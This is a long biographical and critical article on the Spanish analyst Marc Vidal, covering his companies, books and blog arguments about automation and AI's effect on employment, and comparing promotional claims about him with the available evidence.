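# Marc Vidal: career, books and public commentary of a Spanish analyst of the digital economy

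## Training, early work and companies

Marc Vidal is a Spanish consultant, author, broadcaster and conference speaker. He explains technology and the economy to Spanish-speaking audiences in books, on a blog, on television and in online video. He is best known for his optimism about how AI and robots will affect work. He has also run consultancies and invested in startups.

Descriptions of Vidal use the terms digital transformation, Industry 4.0 and *divulgador*. Digital transformation means using digital technology to change how a company works and earns money, beyond computerising its existing processes. *Case study. Takeaways from Mobile World Congress en CinkHaus*, a Universitat Oberta de Catalunya teaching text by Gómez Casanovas, uses the term similarly, for a rethinking of the whole organisation that goes further than online sales or social networks. Industry 4.0, or the fourth industrial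 revolution, is the spread of connected machines, data and AI through production. A *divulgador* explains a specialist subject to the general public.

Most biographical notes on Vidal are promotional. Several were written by speakers' bureaus, which sell speakers' talks, and another by his publisher to sell a book. The fullest, HiCue Speakers' *Marc Vidal*, ends with an invitation to ask the agency for his fee. The notes also seem to borrow from one another. In All American Speakers' *Marc Vidal*, the company's name is missing from the statement that Vidal "currently leads, which has a presence in 11 countries". Speakers Academy, whose note makes the same points in the same order, names the company as Idodi. Two agencies may therefore agree only because they worked from the same text. The notes are not always current either. All American Speakers marks its profile as updated in April 2024,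 but the most recent books it lists date from 2014.

### Training and a job in the stock market

People often call Vidal an economist, but the agencies mostly prefer "economic analyst", and their notes name no degree in any subject. Neither does the author's note in Planeta de Libros' 2019 press sheet for his book *La era de la humanidad*. The agencies' notes mention universities only as places where he taught or belonged to a research group. He may still have a degree, but an agency selling talks by an economic analyst would have good reason to mention an economics qualification if it knew of one.

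Vidal describes his first career in *Crisis or revolution?*, an undated post on his website. He recalls becoming a stock market broker, a job that meant moving up the ranks and the pay scale, with a promotion or a new office from time to time. He writes that he found it "tremendously calming" to know where he was going, but that the evidence of stability then began to make him so anxious that he resigned and started a business.

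The post doesn't name the employer or the new business, and it gives no dates. In it, Vidal argues that a person should live through upheaval as a revolution rather than a crisis, and he uses the brokerage story to illustrate instability, one of the four traits he recommends. The post is therefore better evidence of how he sees his career than of its chronology. Speakers Academy and All American Speakers give a compatible but vaguer account, in which he started out in large companies and soon came to prefer startups. HiCue Speakers doesn't mention the brokerage and traces his first successful company to a venture in Paris when he was 17, which he later turned into a book.

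In a second post, which contains a tweet from May 2013, Vidal writes that he had been travelling to Latin America on business for two decades and remembered Bogotá as it was eighteen years earlier. On his own account, then, he was doing business in Colombia by the mid-1990s.

### The count of companies

Speakers Academy credits Vidal with founding ten companies in Europe and America, while All American Speakers credits him with a dozen. Neither lists them. Available sources connect him with only five specific businesses: Cink, Idodi, a venture fund also called Idodi, the consultancy Allrework, and an Irish company that owns his website. All American Speakers also heads its profile "VP at Openshopen", but does not say what Openshopen did or when he worked there.

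The larger figure may include companies that he helped but did not found. In the 2013 post he describes a plan to seek investors for "almost ten different companies from the pool we manage or mentor". A startup's mentor could loosely be called one of its founders, especially in a sales text, but there is no evidence that the agencies counted this way.

### Cink

According to HiCue Speakers, Vidal founded the digital consultancy Cink, which the multinational Llorente y Cuenca bought years later. There is more independent evidence about Cink than about his other companies, so it is the best check on how far the promotional notes can be trusted.

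In September 2015 the Holmes Report (2015), a trade publication for the public relations industry, reported that the communications firm Llorente & Cuenca had acquired 60 percent of Cink. Cink was then based in Barcelona with a staff of 20, and its work ranged from planning digital transformations to building prototypes. The deal was Llorente & Cuenca's first since the French private equity firm MBO Partenaires had invested in it to fund growth. The Holmes Report did not give the price or say who sold the shares.

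It named Sergio Cortés as "founder and CEO of Cink" and did not mention Vidal. UNO Magazine's *Sergio Cortés* likewise calls Cortés founder and president of Cink and a partner at Llorente & Cuenca. UNO is the magazine of Llorente & Cuenca, the buyer, so its account of the firm's new partner is hardly a second independent source.

Gómez Casanovas gives an inside view of the business a few months after the sale. She describes a round table that Cink held on 1 March 2016, days after the Mobile World Congress, the big annual mobile phone fair in Barcelona. Cink hosted it at CinkHaus, its own venue in the city centre, which had room for 50 people seated or 150 standing. It invited speakers from Mobile World Capital, FC Barcelona, the online course provider Udacity and the banking service ImaginBank, and used the morning to present its own study of the difficulties large companies had with mobile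 technology. One purpose of such events was to find clients. The moderator was the company's chief executive, whom she calls its founder, in the singular. She says Cink chose him partly to build up his personal brand.

A company promoting one man as its public face has little reason to mention a co-founder who has left, so the silence about Vidal in 2015 and 2016 is weaker evidence than it first seems. Both accounts could be true if Vidal and Cortés started Cink together and Vidal left before the sale. His 2013 post also suggests this, since by then he was writing about Idodi as the business he was building. But this is a reconstruction that no company record or early press report supports, and the years in which Cink began and Vidal left are not established. Only HiCue Speakers says he founded it; the other two agencies and Planeta de Libros do not mention Cink.

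HiCue Speakers also leaves out the company's later insolvency. On 26 September 2018, three years after the sale, a commercial court in Barcelona declared Cink Shaking Business, S.L. insolvent, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2018), Spain's official gazette. The proceedings were voluntary, which under Spanish law means the company itself applied for them. The court suspended the company's control of its own affairs, appointed the law firm Ceca Magán as administrator and gave creditors a month to register their claims. The notice names neither Vidal nor Cortés, so it is not evidence that either man was running the company by then.

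The *Documento informativo de incorporación al segmento BME Growth de BME MTF Equity* (2021), a prospectus-like document that Llorente & Cuenca (now trading as LLYC) prepared for a stock market listing, names the six main acquisitions made after MBO Partenaires invested in the company. They run from November 2015 to November 2020, and Cink is not among them. LLYC does not give a reason for the omission, but Cink's insolvency is a natural explanation, because a company courting investors gains nothing by drawing attention to a purchase that failed within three years. Size cannot be the reason, since one of the six, a public affairs consultancy called Diplolicy, had a single employee.

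The sentence in the bureau biography is accurate about the sale, if a majority stake counts as an acquisition. Its claim about the founding is unconfirmed, and it leaves out what eventually happened to the company.

### Idodi and its venture fund

Idodi was a business that advised and developed startups, and Speakers Academy describes Vidal as its chief executive. In his 2013 post, Vidal discussed an article on nine cities that were emerging as centres for startups, and wrote that Idodi "and its spin-offs" were already at work in three of them, Bogotá, Lisbon and Dublin. He added that most requests to invest in the companies he supervised came from the countries in the article, far more than from Spain. The post does not contradict the agencies' figure of 11 countries, because he was only naming the cities in the article where Idodi had bases. But no other source supports that figure, and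 Speakers Academy's wording is loose enough that the 11 countries could be where Idodi's clients were based.

Idodi Venture Capital, the fund that grew up under the same name, was a pledge fund, in which investors promise money and then decide deal by deal whether to put it in. Vidal was chairman. A 2015 Irish Tech News article, *Idodi Venture Capital is a Spanish and Irish independent firm that invests*, names him and Carlos Guerrero, a Barcelona lawyer who specialised in technology funds, as its promoters. The partners, all well known in Spain, were the advertisers Risto Mejide and Marc Ros, the economist and fund manager Daniel Lacalle, and the private investor Carlos Blanco. The plan was to back young companies that already had a working product, give them legal help, training and English lessons in Ireland, and send them on to the British and American markets.

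The fund's first three investments were in Let Me Space, a marketplace for spare storage space; Kompyte, whose software tracked a company's competitors; and ThePayPro, a financial technology company that had started in Barcelona and moved to London. By January 2017 the fund had made seven investments, according to Irish Tech News (2017). The two newest were in Adictik, an app in which users made advertisements, and HeyGo, another app.

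Both articles read like press releases, down to the praise, and the site invites companies to get in touch if they want to be featured. Even so, their figures show that the fund was growing more slowly than planned. In 2015 it had paid out a little over 300,000 euros, spoke of 600,000 in the coming months and hoped to have two million committed the year after. In January 2017 it had paid out "more than 500,000 euros" and reported another million raised for future deals. Its investments were small, averaging roughly 70,000 euros per company.

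At least one of these investments has outside confirmation. Kibo Ventures' *Jordi Vidal*, a staff profile at another investment firm, lists Idodi Venture Capital among four backers that together put three million euros into Deliberry, a food delivery startup where the employee had worked. ONE's *Idodi Venture Capital*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of startups, says the fund launched in 2014 and is based in Barcelona, while the 2017 article says it launched "one year ago" and has offices in Dublin. The second date is too late, since the fund was already announcing investments in 2015. It is unclear whether or how the fund ended. Planeta de Libros did not mention it in 2019, and HiCue Speakers does not mention it either.

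### Allrework and the Irish company

Vidal now runs Allrework, a consultancy linked from his website. HiCue Speakers and Planeta de Libros both name him as its head. *Allrework*, the firm's entry in the Sortlist agency directory, places it in Madrid and describes its business as helping organisations adapt to AI, virtual reality, blockchain, robotics and the internet of things. According to HiCue Speakers, Vidal has applied "Disrupt Thinking", his own method for devising new business models, in more than a hundred companies.

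Sortlist gives 2008 as Allrework's founding year. That is hard to reconcile with the older agency notes, which cover his career up to about 2014 and never mention the company. The year may refer to an earlier business or to when he began consulting, and a directory entry is weak evidence in any case.

HiCue Speakers says Vidal's clients include Microsoft, Amazon, Allianz, Mercedes-Benz and a dozen governments. Planeta de Libros gives a different list, which includes BASF, Merck and Hitachi. Only IBM, Oracle and Ricoh appear on both. Neither list gives projects, dates or results. Vidal also gives paid talks to companies, so "client" could mean a company that hired him for a year of consulting or for a single talk.

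Marc Vidal's *Publicidad y patrocinio*, the page where he offers sponsorship to brands, lists the website's owner as Ceithre Seamair Duilleog Limited, with registration number 518304 and a registered office at the Digital Hub in Dublin. The company's name combines the Irish words for "four", "clover" and "leaf". The page includes audience figures from November 2026, so the arrangement is current. In 2015, Irish Tech News named the company as the principal shareholder of the venture fund Idodi Venture Capital, which also had its offices at the Digital Hub, and described the company's business as promoting digital startups and online shops.

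The company looks very much like Vidal's own holding company, but neither page says so or gives him a title in it. Its filings with the Irish register, which can be found by company number, would name the directors.

### Teaching and advisory posts

Vidal's biographies link him to the University of Barcelona, through its continuing education institute, IL3, and to the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. They also link him to two organisations that support digital business, Mobile World Capital and Conector. Mobile World Capital, the public-private initiative behind the Barcelona phone fair, ran an innovation programme called d-LAB. Conector is an accelerator that gives young companies a period of training and introductions.

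| Post | HiCue Speakers | Planeta de Libros | All American Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate course, University of Barcelona | Created and directed a course in digital strategy at IL3 | Former director of the same course | Current director of "Community Manager & Social Media" |
| New Economy research group, Universidad Politécnica de Madrid | Former member | Former member | Current member |
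| d-LAB, Mobile World Capital | Adviser | Adviser | Not mentioned |
| Conector | Adviser | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The evidence for all four posts comes from these notes, not from the institutions, so even three agreeing entries are still one side's account. The notes' tenses allow rough dating. All American Speakers, whose text seems to date from about 2014, describes him as still directing the Barcelona course and belonging to the Madrid group, while by October 2019 Planeta de Libros used the past tense for both. The different course titles could mean two courses, or one that was renamed as the term "community manager" went out of fashion.

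HiCue Speakers also lists Vidal as a member of the Laboratoire Européen d'Anticipation Politique, a think tank, and as the first director of *Westinghouse New Economy*, a magazine that no longer exists. Both HiCue and All American Speakers describe him as a business school teacher, but neither agency names a school.

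## His books and their reception

Vidal has published three books with imprints of Planeta, a Spanish publishing group, and speakers' bureaus credit him with at least one earlier title. He writes in Spanish for general readers. His subject has moved from Spaniards' dependence on the state to his own first business, and then to automation.

| Title | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Crónica de una crisis anunciada* ("Chronicle of a crisis foretold") | Not established | Probably 2010 or earlier |
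| *Contra la cultura del subsidio* ("Against the culture of subsidy") | Gestión 2000 | 16 November 2010 |
| *Una hormiga en París* ("An ant in Paris") | Alienta | 15 October 2013 |
| *La era de la humanidad* ("The age of humanity") | Deusto | 22 October 2019 |

### The first book and the doubtful titles

*Crónica de una crisis anunciada* is the most obscure of the four. HiCue Speakers includes it among his books without giving a publisher or year. The book seems to exist, since HiCue links to an Amazon listing whose number, 8461304640, is a valid ISBN with the prefix for Spain, 84. It probably came out by 2010, because All American Speakers puts it first in a list of his titles, just before the 2010 book. Planeta omits it from its author notes, which would make sense if Vidal published it himself or with another publisher.

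The book's publication year affects whether it supports the agencies' claim that Vidal foresaw the 2008 crisis. The title, a play on Gabriel García Márquez's novel *Crónica de una muerte anunciada*, fits that claim, but a book from 2009 would have described a crisis that had already begun.

All American Speakers is also the only source for two more titles, *END* and *Up in the Cloud*, which it dates to 2014. Its list is unreliable. It includes a *Low Cost Grant Culture* dated 2000, which looks like a garbled second entry for *Contra la cultura del subsidio*, whose imprint has "2000" in its name. Planeta mentions "several books" but names only two of the earlier ones, so its omission of *END* and *Up in the Cloud* doesn't rule them out. They are unconfirmed as books by Vidal, and could be short e-books or projects that he announced and never finished.

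Another agency, Experiencias, is even less reliable. Its page *Marc Vidal* credits him with *An Ant at the Elephants' Congress*, *The Age of Connected Humanity* and *Blockchain Code*. No publisher's record supports any of them, and the first two look like garbled versions of real titles. HiCue's profile puts the description of a talk called "Reworld" under the heading "Books", which can also mislead a quick reader.

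### *Contra la cultura del subsidio*

In his 2010 book, Vidal attacks what he sees as a Spanish habit of living off the state. Planeta de Libros' press sheet, *Contra la cultura del subsidio* (2010), opens by contrasting economics students in the United States, who want to start companies, with those in Spain, who want to be civil servants. Vidal blames politicians for treating public money as unlimited and citizens for demanding subsidies without thinking about the cost.

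He supports his argument by comparing Spain with other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By his account, Spain is among the most interventionist members, puts the most obstacles in the way of new companies and has the fewest entrepreneurs. The publisher gives no figures for these claims. Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show that culture is the cause, because a country that makes companies hard to start will have few entrepreneurs however ambitious its people are.

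According to the publisher's press sheet, Vidal also describes the entrepreneurial spirit and recommends policies to give Spain more initiative, but the sheet does not list them. His complaints suggest that he would favour fewer subsidies and simpler rules for new companies.

Vidal uses the phrase *microburguesía low cost*, or "low-cost micro-bourgeoisie", for citizens who conform and have no ambition to grow. He explains the idea more fully in *Forbidden Phrases*, an undated blog post. People no longer need to be middle class to live a middle-class life, he writes, because they only need a willing lender to consume. He says they know that they enjoy privileges no earlier generation had, yet can't face taking control of their own lives. In *A world without employment*, he uses the phrase for what replaces the middle classes as they shrink, which is more an economic condition than a weakness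 of character.

The post also contains his main anecdote on the subject, about a winter lecture he gave for some years in Seville to about a thousand economics students, most of them in their final year. Halfway through, he would ask who meant to start a project or a business within five years, and barely a dozen would raise their hands. Only a few more raised them for the civil service. He then asked the rest, well over half the hall, whether they wanted to be arms dealers, footballers or contestants on *Big Brother*, and they laughed. Vidal blames this on "the environment we have created", which he thinks dulls the wish to act, rather than on the students.

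The anecdote only partly supports the claim on the press sheet. Most of the students chose neither business nor the civil service, so Vidal found indecision, or perhaps a reluctance to raise a hand in front of a thousand people. He also doesn't report polling an American audience for comparison.

His statistics are open to a similar objection. He writes that the share of young Spaniards with full economic independence fell from 26% in 2004 to 11% in 2011, and calls the result "parasitic dependency on one's family". But Spain's job market collapsed in the middle of that period. Young people who can't find steady work stay with their parents whether or not they have ambition, and Vidal himself predicts in the same passage that these students will find only temporary jobs.

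No published reply to the book has come to light, but academics have criticised its general message. Santos Ortega's *La política en manos de los empresarios* (2018) examines how the entrepreneur became a central figure in Spanish public life and a supposed answer to the economic crisis, and how this thinking spread into laws and large government programmes. Fernàndez-Aragonès's *El emprendedor como sujeto hipermoderno* (2023) describes a neoliberal story in which the only way out of a crisis is for citizens to become more flexible and enterprising and to accept less secure work. On this view, telling people to be entrepreneurs shifts the burden of a failed economy onto them.

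Vidal and his critics disagree about where the fault lies. He starts from what people want, while they start from what the economy offers people. His best answer would be that Spain put up barriers to new companies long before 2008, so the crisis can't explain them. That would be a good argument for changing the rules, but a weaker one for criticizing citizens.

Vidal's sympathies also show in his endorsement of *Viaje a la libertad económica*, a free-market book by Daniel Lacalle, a partner in Idodi Venture Capital. He praises Lacalle as an example to people who decide to take charge of their own lives. The endorsement describes Vidal as an "economist and entrepreneur".

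### *Una hormiga en París*

Three years later Vidal offered his own life as the counterexample in *Una hormiga en París*, a memoir with business advice. The subtitle in Nextory's e-book listing states that great successes begin with a small victory.

Vidal moved to Paris at 17, where HiCue Speakers writes that he "escaped" and created "a very special company" to survive. HiCue also says that he tried to introduce new ideas into a group of "oriental musicians" and learned from his mistakes what worked. The group was presumably the company, although HiCue doesn't say so. HiCue dates his first successful company to years later, so he seems to have gained more experience than money in Paris.

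Vidal's account of these events may well be true, but he is the only known source for it. His publisher and his agencies repeat it without giving a year, the name of the group or the company, or an account from anyone else who was there.

According to Planeta de Libros, the chief lesson of *Una hormiga en París* (2013) is that anyone starting a business must fight for their own dreams. Vidal's working method is to observe, research, listen and analyse, then set up the company quickly. HiCue puts more weight on learning from failure, and says that his talk based on the book includes ten rules for innovation.

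The method is sensible, and the advice to listen and analyse first usefully tempers the advice to follow a dream. But one man's career can only illustrate such lessons, especially since people who fought for their dreams and lost their savings seldom get to publish books about it.

### *La era de la humanidad*

Vidal's longest book about technology is *La era de la humanidad: hacia la quinta revolución industrial*, which has 424 pages according to *The Era Of Humanity* (2019), Planeta de Libros' foreign-rights page. He treats the fourth industrial revolution as a prelude to a fifth, in which automated intelligence will spread much further, disrupt social life more than anyone can now predict and change how companies deal with consumers. That unpredictability makes it hard for the book to provide the "realistic and encouraging map" of the future that Planeta de Libros promises readers.

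The phrase "fifth industrial revolution" had no settled meaning in 2019. Four weeks after Vidal's book came out, the same imprint published Inma Martínez's *The 5th Industrial Revolution* (Planeta de Libros, 2019), which is about the space industry.

The fullest outside account of Vidal's book is a two-page review by Emil Osorio Llanos (2021) in *Mediaciones Sociales*, an academic journal hosted by the Complutense University of Madrid. He describes the book as having four parts, which move from the recent past to the predicted revolution.

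In **"No era una crisis" ("It wasn't a crisis")**, Vidal argues that the years after 2008 brought a deflation of capital rather than an ordinary downturn and recovery. He calls the supposed recovery a "social deflation", a term he uses for a fall in the security that a job provides. The economy creates work again, he argues, but the work is disposable and the people who do it have little stability. He considers Spain an especially clear case.

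He had tried out parts of this argument on his blog. In *Crisis or revolution?* Vidal wrote that people who live through an upheaval call it a crisis, while those who survive it or study it later call it a revolution. In *Taking advantage of the current economic situation*, he pointed out that some countries grow by more than four percent a year and still have widespread poverty. He expected Spain to leave its recession in a little over two years, but regarded that as an arithmetical event and a poor measure of whether people were doing well.

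The distinction matters for the rest of the book because a country can wait for the old jobs to return after an ordinary downturn, but waiting is a mistake if the structure of the economy has changed. Vidal also departs somewhat from his 2010 book by attributing more to structural change and less to citizens' attitudes. Osorio Llanos thinks the pandemic bore out the diagnosis. The pandemic did expose how fragile many Spanish jobs were, but it didn't show whether the cause was a deflation of capital, Spanish labour law or something else.

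In "Un mundo automatizado" ("An automated world"), Vidal explains smart cities, which use sensors and data to run their services, and blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. He also discusses the growing importance of algorithms, with examples including the FBI, which he says holds more than 52 million biometric traits.

He connects these technologies to two public debates. One concerns basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It is relevant because if machines do much of the work, most households will no longer get their income from wages. Osorio Llanos writes that Vidal discusses basic income but doesn't say that Vidal supports it. Supporting it would be awkward for him, since a state payment that requires no work is close to what he attacked in 2010. He could reply that a subsidy that replaces available work differs from an income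 paid when work has disappeared.

The other debate is about shared ethical standards, which Vidal considers necessary because of advances in cognitive science. He describes Quixote, software by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech that extracts social conventions from stories and uses them to determine how a robot should behave among people. The example suits his purpose because Quixote is based on the idea that engineers can build good conduct into a robot. But it doesn't settle whose stories the robot should learn from, and therefore whose standards it would share.

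*La empresa autoajustable* ("The self-adjusting company") sketches several futures for industry. Vidal argues that the solid structures of banks and large companies already belong to the past and that firms need to change sooner than they think. He returns several times to the slowness of Spain and Latin America, where he works as a consultant on this kind of change. That doesn't make him wrong, but he stands to gain commercially if companies see the change as urgent.

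**The fifth industrial revolution.** In the last part, Vidal describes a world where production depends entirely on machines and people study throughout their lives. He also writes about "hacked" humans and a singularity that is both technological and human. A technological singularity usually means the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next.

Vidal is hopeful because he thinks computers and robots will take over routine tasks and material worries, leaving people free to follow their passions. He thinks the machines will also improve the parts of a job that depend on human contact. His example is the doctor, who could treat patients with more care once machines had taken on other work.

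Vidal doesn't think this will happen by itself. He says the real difficulty is how governments, civil society and businesses direct the technology. In the example of the doctor, a hospital that saves an hour of the doctor's time can give it to patients or employ fewer doctors. The choice depends on budgets, regulation and what patients will accept.

This condition makes the thesis more credible than a plain promise of progress, but also harder to prove wrong. If automation makes life worse, Vidal can say that institutions directed it badly. To make his forecast testable, he would need to state which policies lead to the good outcome and by when.

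### The review in *Mediaciones Sociales*

Osorio Llanos likes the book. He thinks its greatest success is gathering scattered information about technology into one account, using stories, data and quotations, some of them from Vidal's consulting work in Ireland. He finds it easy to read but solid enough for a newcomer, and he credits Vidal with avoiding both science-fiction doom and complacency.

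The reviewer writes that the book doesn't seem to add much for specialists who make decisions and plans about technology, but he thinks it would be unfair to hold this against Vidal, who wrote for a different audience. He also doesn't blame Vidal for leaving out the pandemic, which began a few months after publication and sped up many of the changes the book describes.

The reviewer says he is not a specialist, so his praise is good evidence that the book works for its intended readers. His remark about experts is more of an impression. He summarises Vidal's claims without testing the figures or forecasts, and notes that plenty of other writing already starts from the same premises.

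O'Reilly's *Notas*, the endnotes to the Spanish book *El factor edad*, cite Vidal's *La era de la humanidad* alongside popular works by Daniel Goleman and Yuval Noah Harari. The notes also cite newspaper articles from 2023, so Vidal's book was still in some use several years after it appeared.

### Editions, translations and the Forbes selection

HiCue Speakers says that *La era de la humanidad* is in its tenth edition, and GSB's *Marc Vidal keynote speaker* repeats the figure in almost the same words. Thinking Heads, another bureau, claims more than 15 editions. Its profile may be more recent, since it mentions a 2024 ranking. Spanish publishers often use *edición* for a reprint, so neither figure implies that Vidal revised the text that many times. Without print runs, the figures also don't show how many copies were sold. The copyright page of a recent copy should show the edition number.

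HiCue and GSB also say that *Una hormiga en París* is available in several languages and that Forbes named it one of ten essential books. Thinking Heads repeats the Forbes claim. None of the three specifies a language, a foreign publisher, a national edition of Forbes or a year.

Planeta mentions neither Forbes nor any translation, even in the author's note on its press sheet for the 2010 book. That note was updated later, since it mentions the 2013 memoir, and it includes a third prize in a European blog competition. Planeta's rights page for *La era de la humanidad* lists no foreign sale, while its page for Martínez's book names a Chinese buyer.

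## The blog and its arguments about AI and work

Vidal was blogging before he published with Planeta, if HiCue Speakers is right that he was already posting in 2006. None of his biographers says when he started. He was a familiar name online by mid-2011 at the latest. *Marc Vidal en Palma*, an undated account by the economist Monserrat of a talk in Mallorca, describes him as younger than people might expect from seeing him on television and in the blogosphere.

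In 2013 Vidal's blog covered startups, the internet and the Spanish economy. *60 seconds on the net* shared an infographic about what people do online in a minute, such as sending 204 million emails. Other posts mixed World Bank rankings and inflation data with complaints about politicians. Both of his posts from the first half of September 2026 are about AI. The later one is an essay of under a thousand words with fourteen links, mostly to news articles.

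HiCue Speakers credits the blog with third prize for best European blog at the EuroBlogs Awards and a mention among the best in Spain. The podcast description in Podder's *El podcast de Marc Vidal* leaves out the word "third", so a reader would assume that Vidal won. Neither source gives a year, and no statement from the organisers has been found. The third prize is still plausible, because a false claim would probably have been for first place.

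### The 2006 prediction

The agency HiCue Speakers reports that people call Vidal one of the analysts who predicted the economic crisis. It says he wrote in 2006 about what happened years later, without alarmism, and treated it as a historic opportunity. According to the Podder description, he anticipated the financial crisis in 2006, and his blog won its award for that reason.

The 2006 posts have not turned up, so it is unclear whether he foresaw a fall in house prices, a banking collapse or just a slowdown, or when he expected it. These details matter because general warnings were not rare by then. Even the Bank of Spain had said that Spanish homes were overpriced.

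Vidal's account is more modest than his agency's. In a late 2013 post, he reproduced part of an interview with the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia*, in which the interviewer called him one of the first to predict the situation. Vidal replied that he "deducted, rather than predicted" it. He explained that he had said an economic process with an unhappy ending would follow, but that it had not been clear the cause would be a deeper change linked to technology. The interview shows that he had this reputation by 2013, but it does not show what he had written to earn it.

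The talk in Palma also casts doubt on the agency's portrayal of Vidal as a calm analyst who saw an opportunity. According to Monserrat, he told the audience that the crisis was less an opportunity than a *putada*, a vulgar word for a rotten turn of events, and warned them not to let anyone sell them self-deception. Either his view changed over the years, or HiCue has attributed the message of his later talks to his 2006 posts.

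A few of his other forecasts are precise enough to check. In Palma he expected euro interest rates to reach 4% by mid-2011, though Monserrat notes that he had no time to explain the data behind the figure. That June, the European Central Bank's main rate was 1.25%, and the twelve-month Euribor, which most Spanish mortgages followed, was a little over 2%. In late 2013 Vidal expected economic and social stagnation to last another four or five years. Spain's economy returned to growth in 2014 and grew by more than 3% in 2015, but unemployment was still above 16% at the end of 2017, so his social forecast was closer than his economic one. He also asked whether Spain was entering deflation, and average prices fell in each of the next three years. These forecasts are few and their results mixed, so they give no reason to accept the 2006 claim without other evidence.

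### From the steam engine to the "broken pact"

In the 2013 interview, Vidal used the example of a factory with 400 workers to explain automation. A steam engine arrives, and two people can do all the work. The other 398 believe they are in an absolute crisis, but society eventually finds places for them in other sectors. Many economists tell a similar story. The example omits how long this takes and who supports the 398 in the meantime.

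He was much less confident in *A world without employment*, an undated post about the ideas of Steve Jurvetson, a Silicon Valley investor. Jurvetson thought the world should worry about the gap between rich and poor rather than about how to employ people who would inevitably lose their jobs. If robots and software take over in every industry, Vidal writes, a small group will control the technology, and almost 80% of people able to work may not find a job. He gives no source or calculation for the 80%. He calls the scenario terrifying, but hopes the same machines could give everyone healthcare, knowledge, culture and food. He ends by asking what the transition will be like and when it will come.

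That fear is absent from "Reworld", a talk he subtitles an optimistic guide against the robot apocalypse. According to HiCue Speakers' summary, robots will work with people instead of replacing them, and workers will lose their jobs to people who are better with computers. The agency promises solid facts and forecasts but lists none.

The slogan is good advice for an individual but a poor forecast for the workforce as a whole. Suppose a skilled user of AI can do the work of five colleagues. Each of the five has a reason to become that user, but if all five learn equally well, the company still needs only one of them unless cheaper work brings in more customers.

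Vidal's tone darkened again in 2026. In an April podcast episode, *¿Desaparece el empleo o está cambiando para siempre?*, Vidal (2026) presents AI as silently eliminating jobs and creating a new inequality based on cognitive skills. His 2 September post is titled "La IA no destruye oficios: vacía por dentro a los que sobran", roughly "AI doesn't destroy trades: it hollows out those that are surplus to requirements". In the Spanish, "those" could be trades or people, but on either reading a job can keep its name while losing much of its content.

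Vidal states the economic side of this view on his *WORKSHOPS* page, which is for a day-long course for managers. He writes that a company can now increase its sales without hiring more people, and calls this the "broken pact" between growth and job creation. He describes the great divide between people who can reinvent themselves and people who can't as cognitive rather than technological.

Companies have been getting more productive by selling more with the same staff since the steam engine. This breaks the pact in the economy as a whole only if the people they don't hire also fail to find work elsewhere. In his 2013 example, Vidal assumed they would find it. He may be right that this time is different, perhaps because AI can also do much of the work in the sectors where displaced people would look next, but he would need to argue for that.

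The most visible change is in how he describes AI. The "Reworld" summary describes it as a tool, not a rival. On the 2026 page, he criticises other workshops for treating AI as a tool and presents it as the environment in which a company exists and competes. The first module is titled "El trabajo ya no existe" ("Work no longer exists"), which is hard to reconcile with a blog post from the same year denying that AI destroys trades. Titles also have to attract customers, so the contrast may exaggerate the change in his thinking.

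His advice has barely changed. He says people must adapt, and that those who use the technology best will win. HiCue Speakers' summary of an older talk and the workshop page both include the line that technology isn't optional but how we use it is. He now says less about what society owes to people who can't adapt, a question he raised in *A world without employment*. This is partly because his audience is managers, who have come to plan for their own companies.

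### Three figures on the workshop page

The English version of Vidal's late 2013 post gives the cost of starting a company in Spain as 4.7% of the nation's GDP, which would be tens of billions of euros. His source, the World Bank, measures the cost against income per person. A translator may have made the mistake.

Marc Vidal promises "hard data" on the workshop page and supports his argument about the broken pact with three figures. He gives no dates for them, but all three date from 2023. None is a count of jobs lost to AI.

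The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could automate 25% of work tasks in the United States, and 46% in office and administrative jobs. The report dates from March 2023, according to a page hosted by the Autonomous University of Barcelona. The bank's economists used a database describing what each occupation involves to judge which tasks the software could do. Their estimate measures exposure, meaning what the technology might be able to do, and doesn't show whether employers will find it worthwhile. The economists expected AI to assist most of the exposed workers rather than replace them.

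Vidal writes that half of current work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060. The figure comes from a scenario-based forecast in a report that the consultancy McKinsey published in June 2023. The range reflects McKinsey's uncertainty about when the halfway point will arrive, rather than a steady change over thirty years. Its fastest scenario reaches that point around 2030 and its slowest around 2060. Because an activity is only part of a job, the forecast does not mean that half of all jobs could be automated.

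Vidal presents a forecast about IBM as something that had already happened. He writes that the company stopped filling 7,800 posts when it paused hiring for functions that AI can take over. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that he expected to pause or slow hiring for roles without customer contact. The company had about 26,000 employees in such roles, and he said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or 7,800, over five years. Two years later he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total employment had gone up because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

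AI is far more capable than it was in early 2023, so a new estimate of what it could automate might well be higher than these figures. But a course with "2026 edition" in its heading should be able to use evidence of what employers have done since then.

The Spanish evidence from 2026 is mixed. El Plural's *Javier Cañizares, CEO de Hirint* (2026), an article on young workers, reports a 5% fall in job offers in computing and telecommunications. The fall fits Vidal's idea of silent losses, since a company that stops advertising for junior staff doesn't have to dismiss anyone. But a weaker market for technology firms could also explain a drop that small, and fewer advertisements don't necessarily mean fewer people in work.

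El Español's opinion article *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos* (2026) makes the opposite case, that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task. This objection to Vidal is weaker than it sounds, because jobs can disappear even if AI can't do any of them completely. If AI does half the tasks of four employees, their employer can give the remaining tasks to two of them and cut the other two jobs.

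According to VIA Empresa's *La IA pot crear més feina de la que destrueix* (2026), studies conclude that more automation doesn't necessarily mean less employment and that much depends on how people use the technology. There is also no sign of a general collapse in Spanish employment, which passed 22 million people for the first time in 2025. However, Vidal's claim is about individual companies, and national totals can rise while many companies grow without hiring. A fair test would follow the same Spanish companies for several years and compare their sales with their headcount, separating those that adopted AI early from the rest.

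### The "fear industry"

On 11 September 2026 Vidal turned from jobs to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. In *La industria del miedo a la IA factura bastante bien* ("The AI fear industry makes pretty good money"), Vidal (2026) notes that the people who make AI also warn that it could wipe out humanity. Nobody sells a product that way, he argues, unless it pays. He thinks this takes only incentives that all point in the same direction, not a conspiracy.

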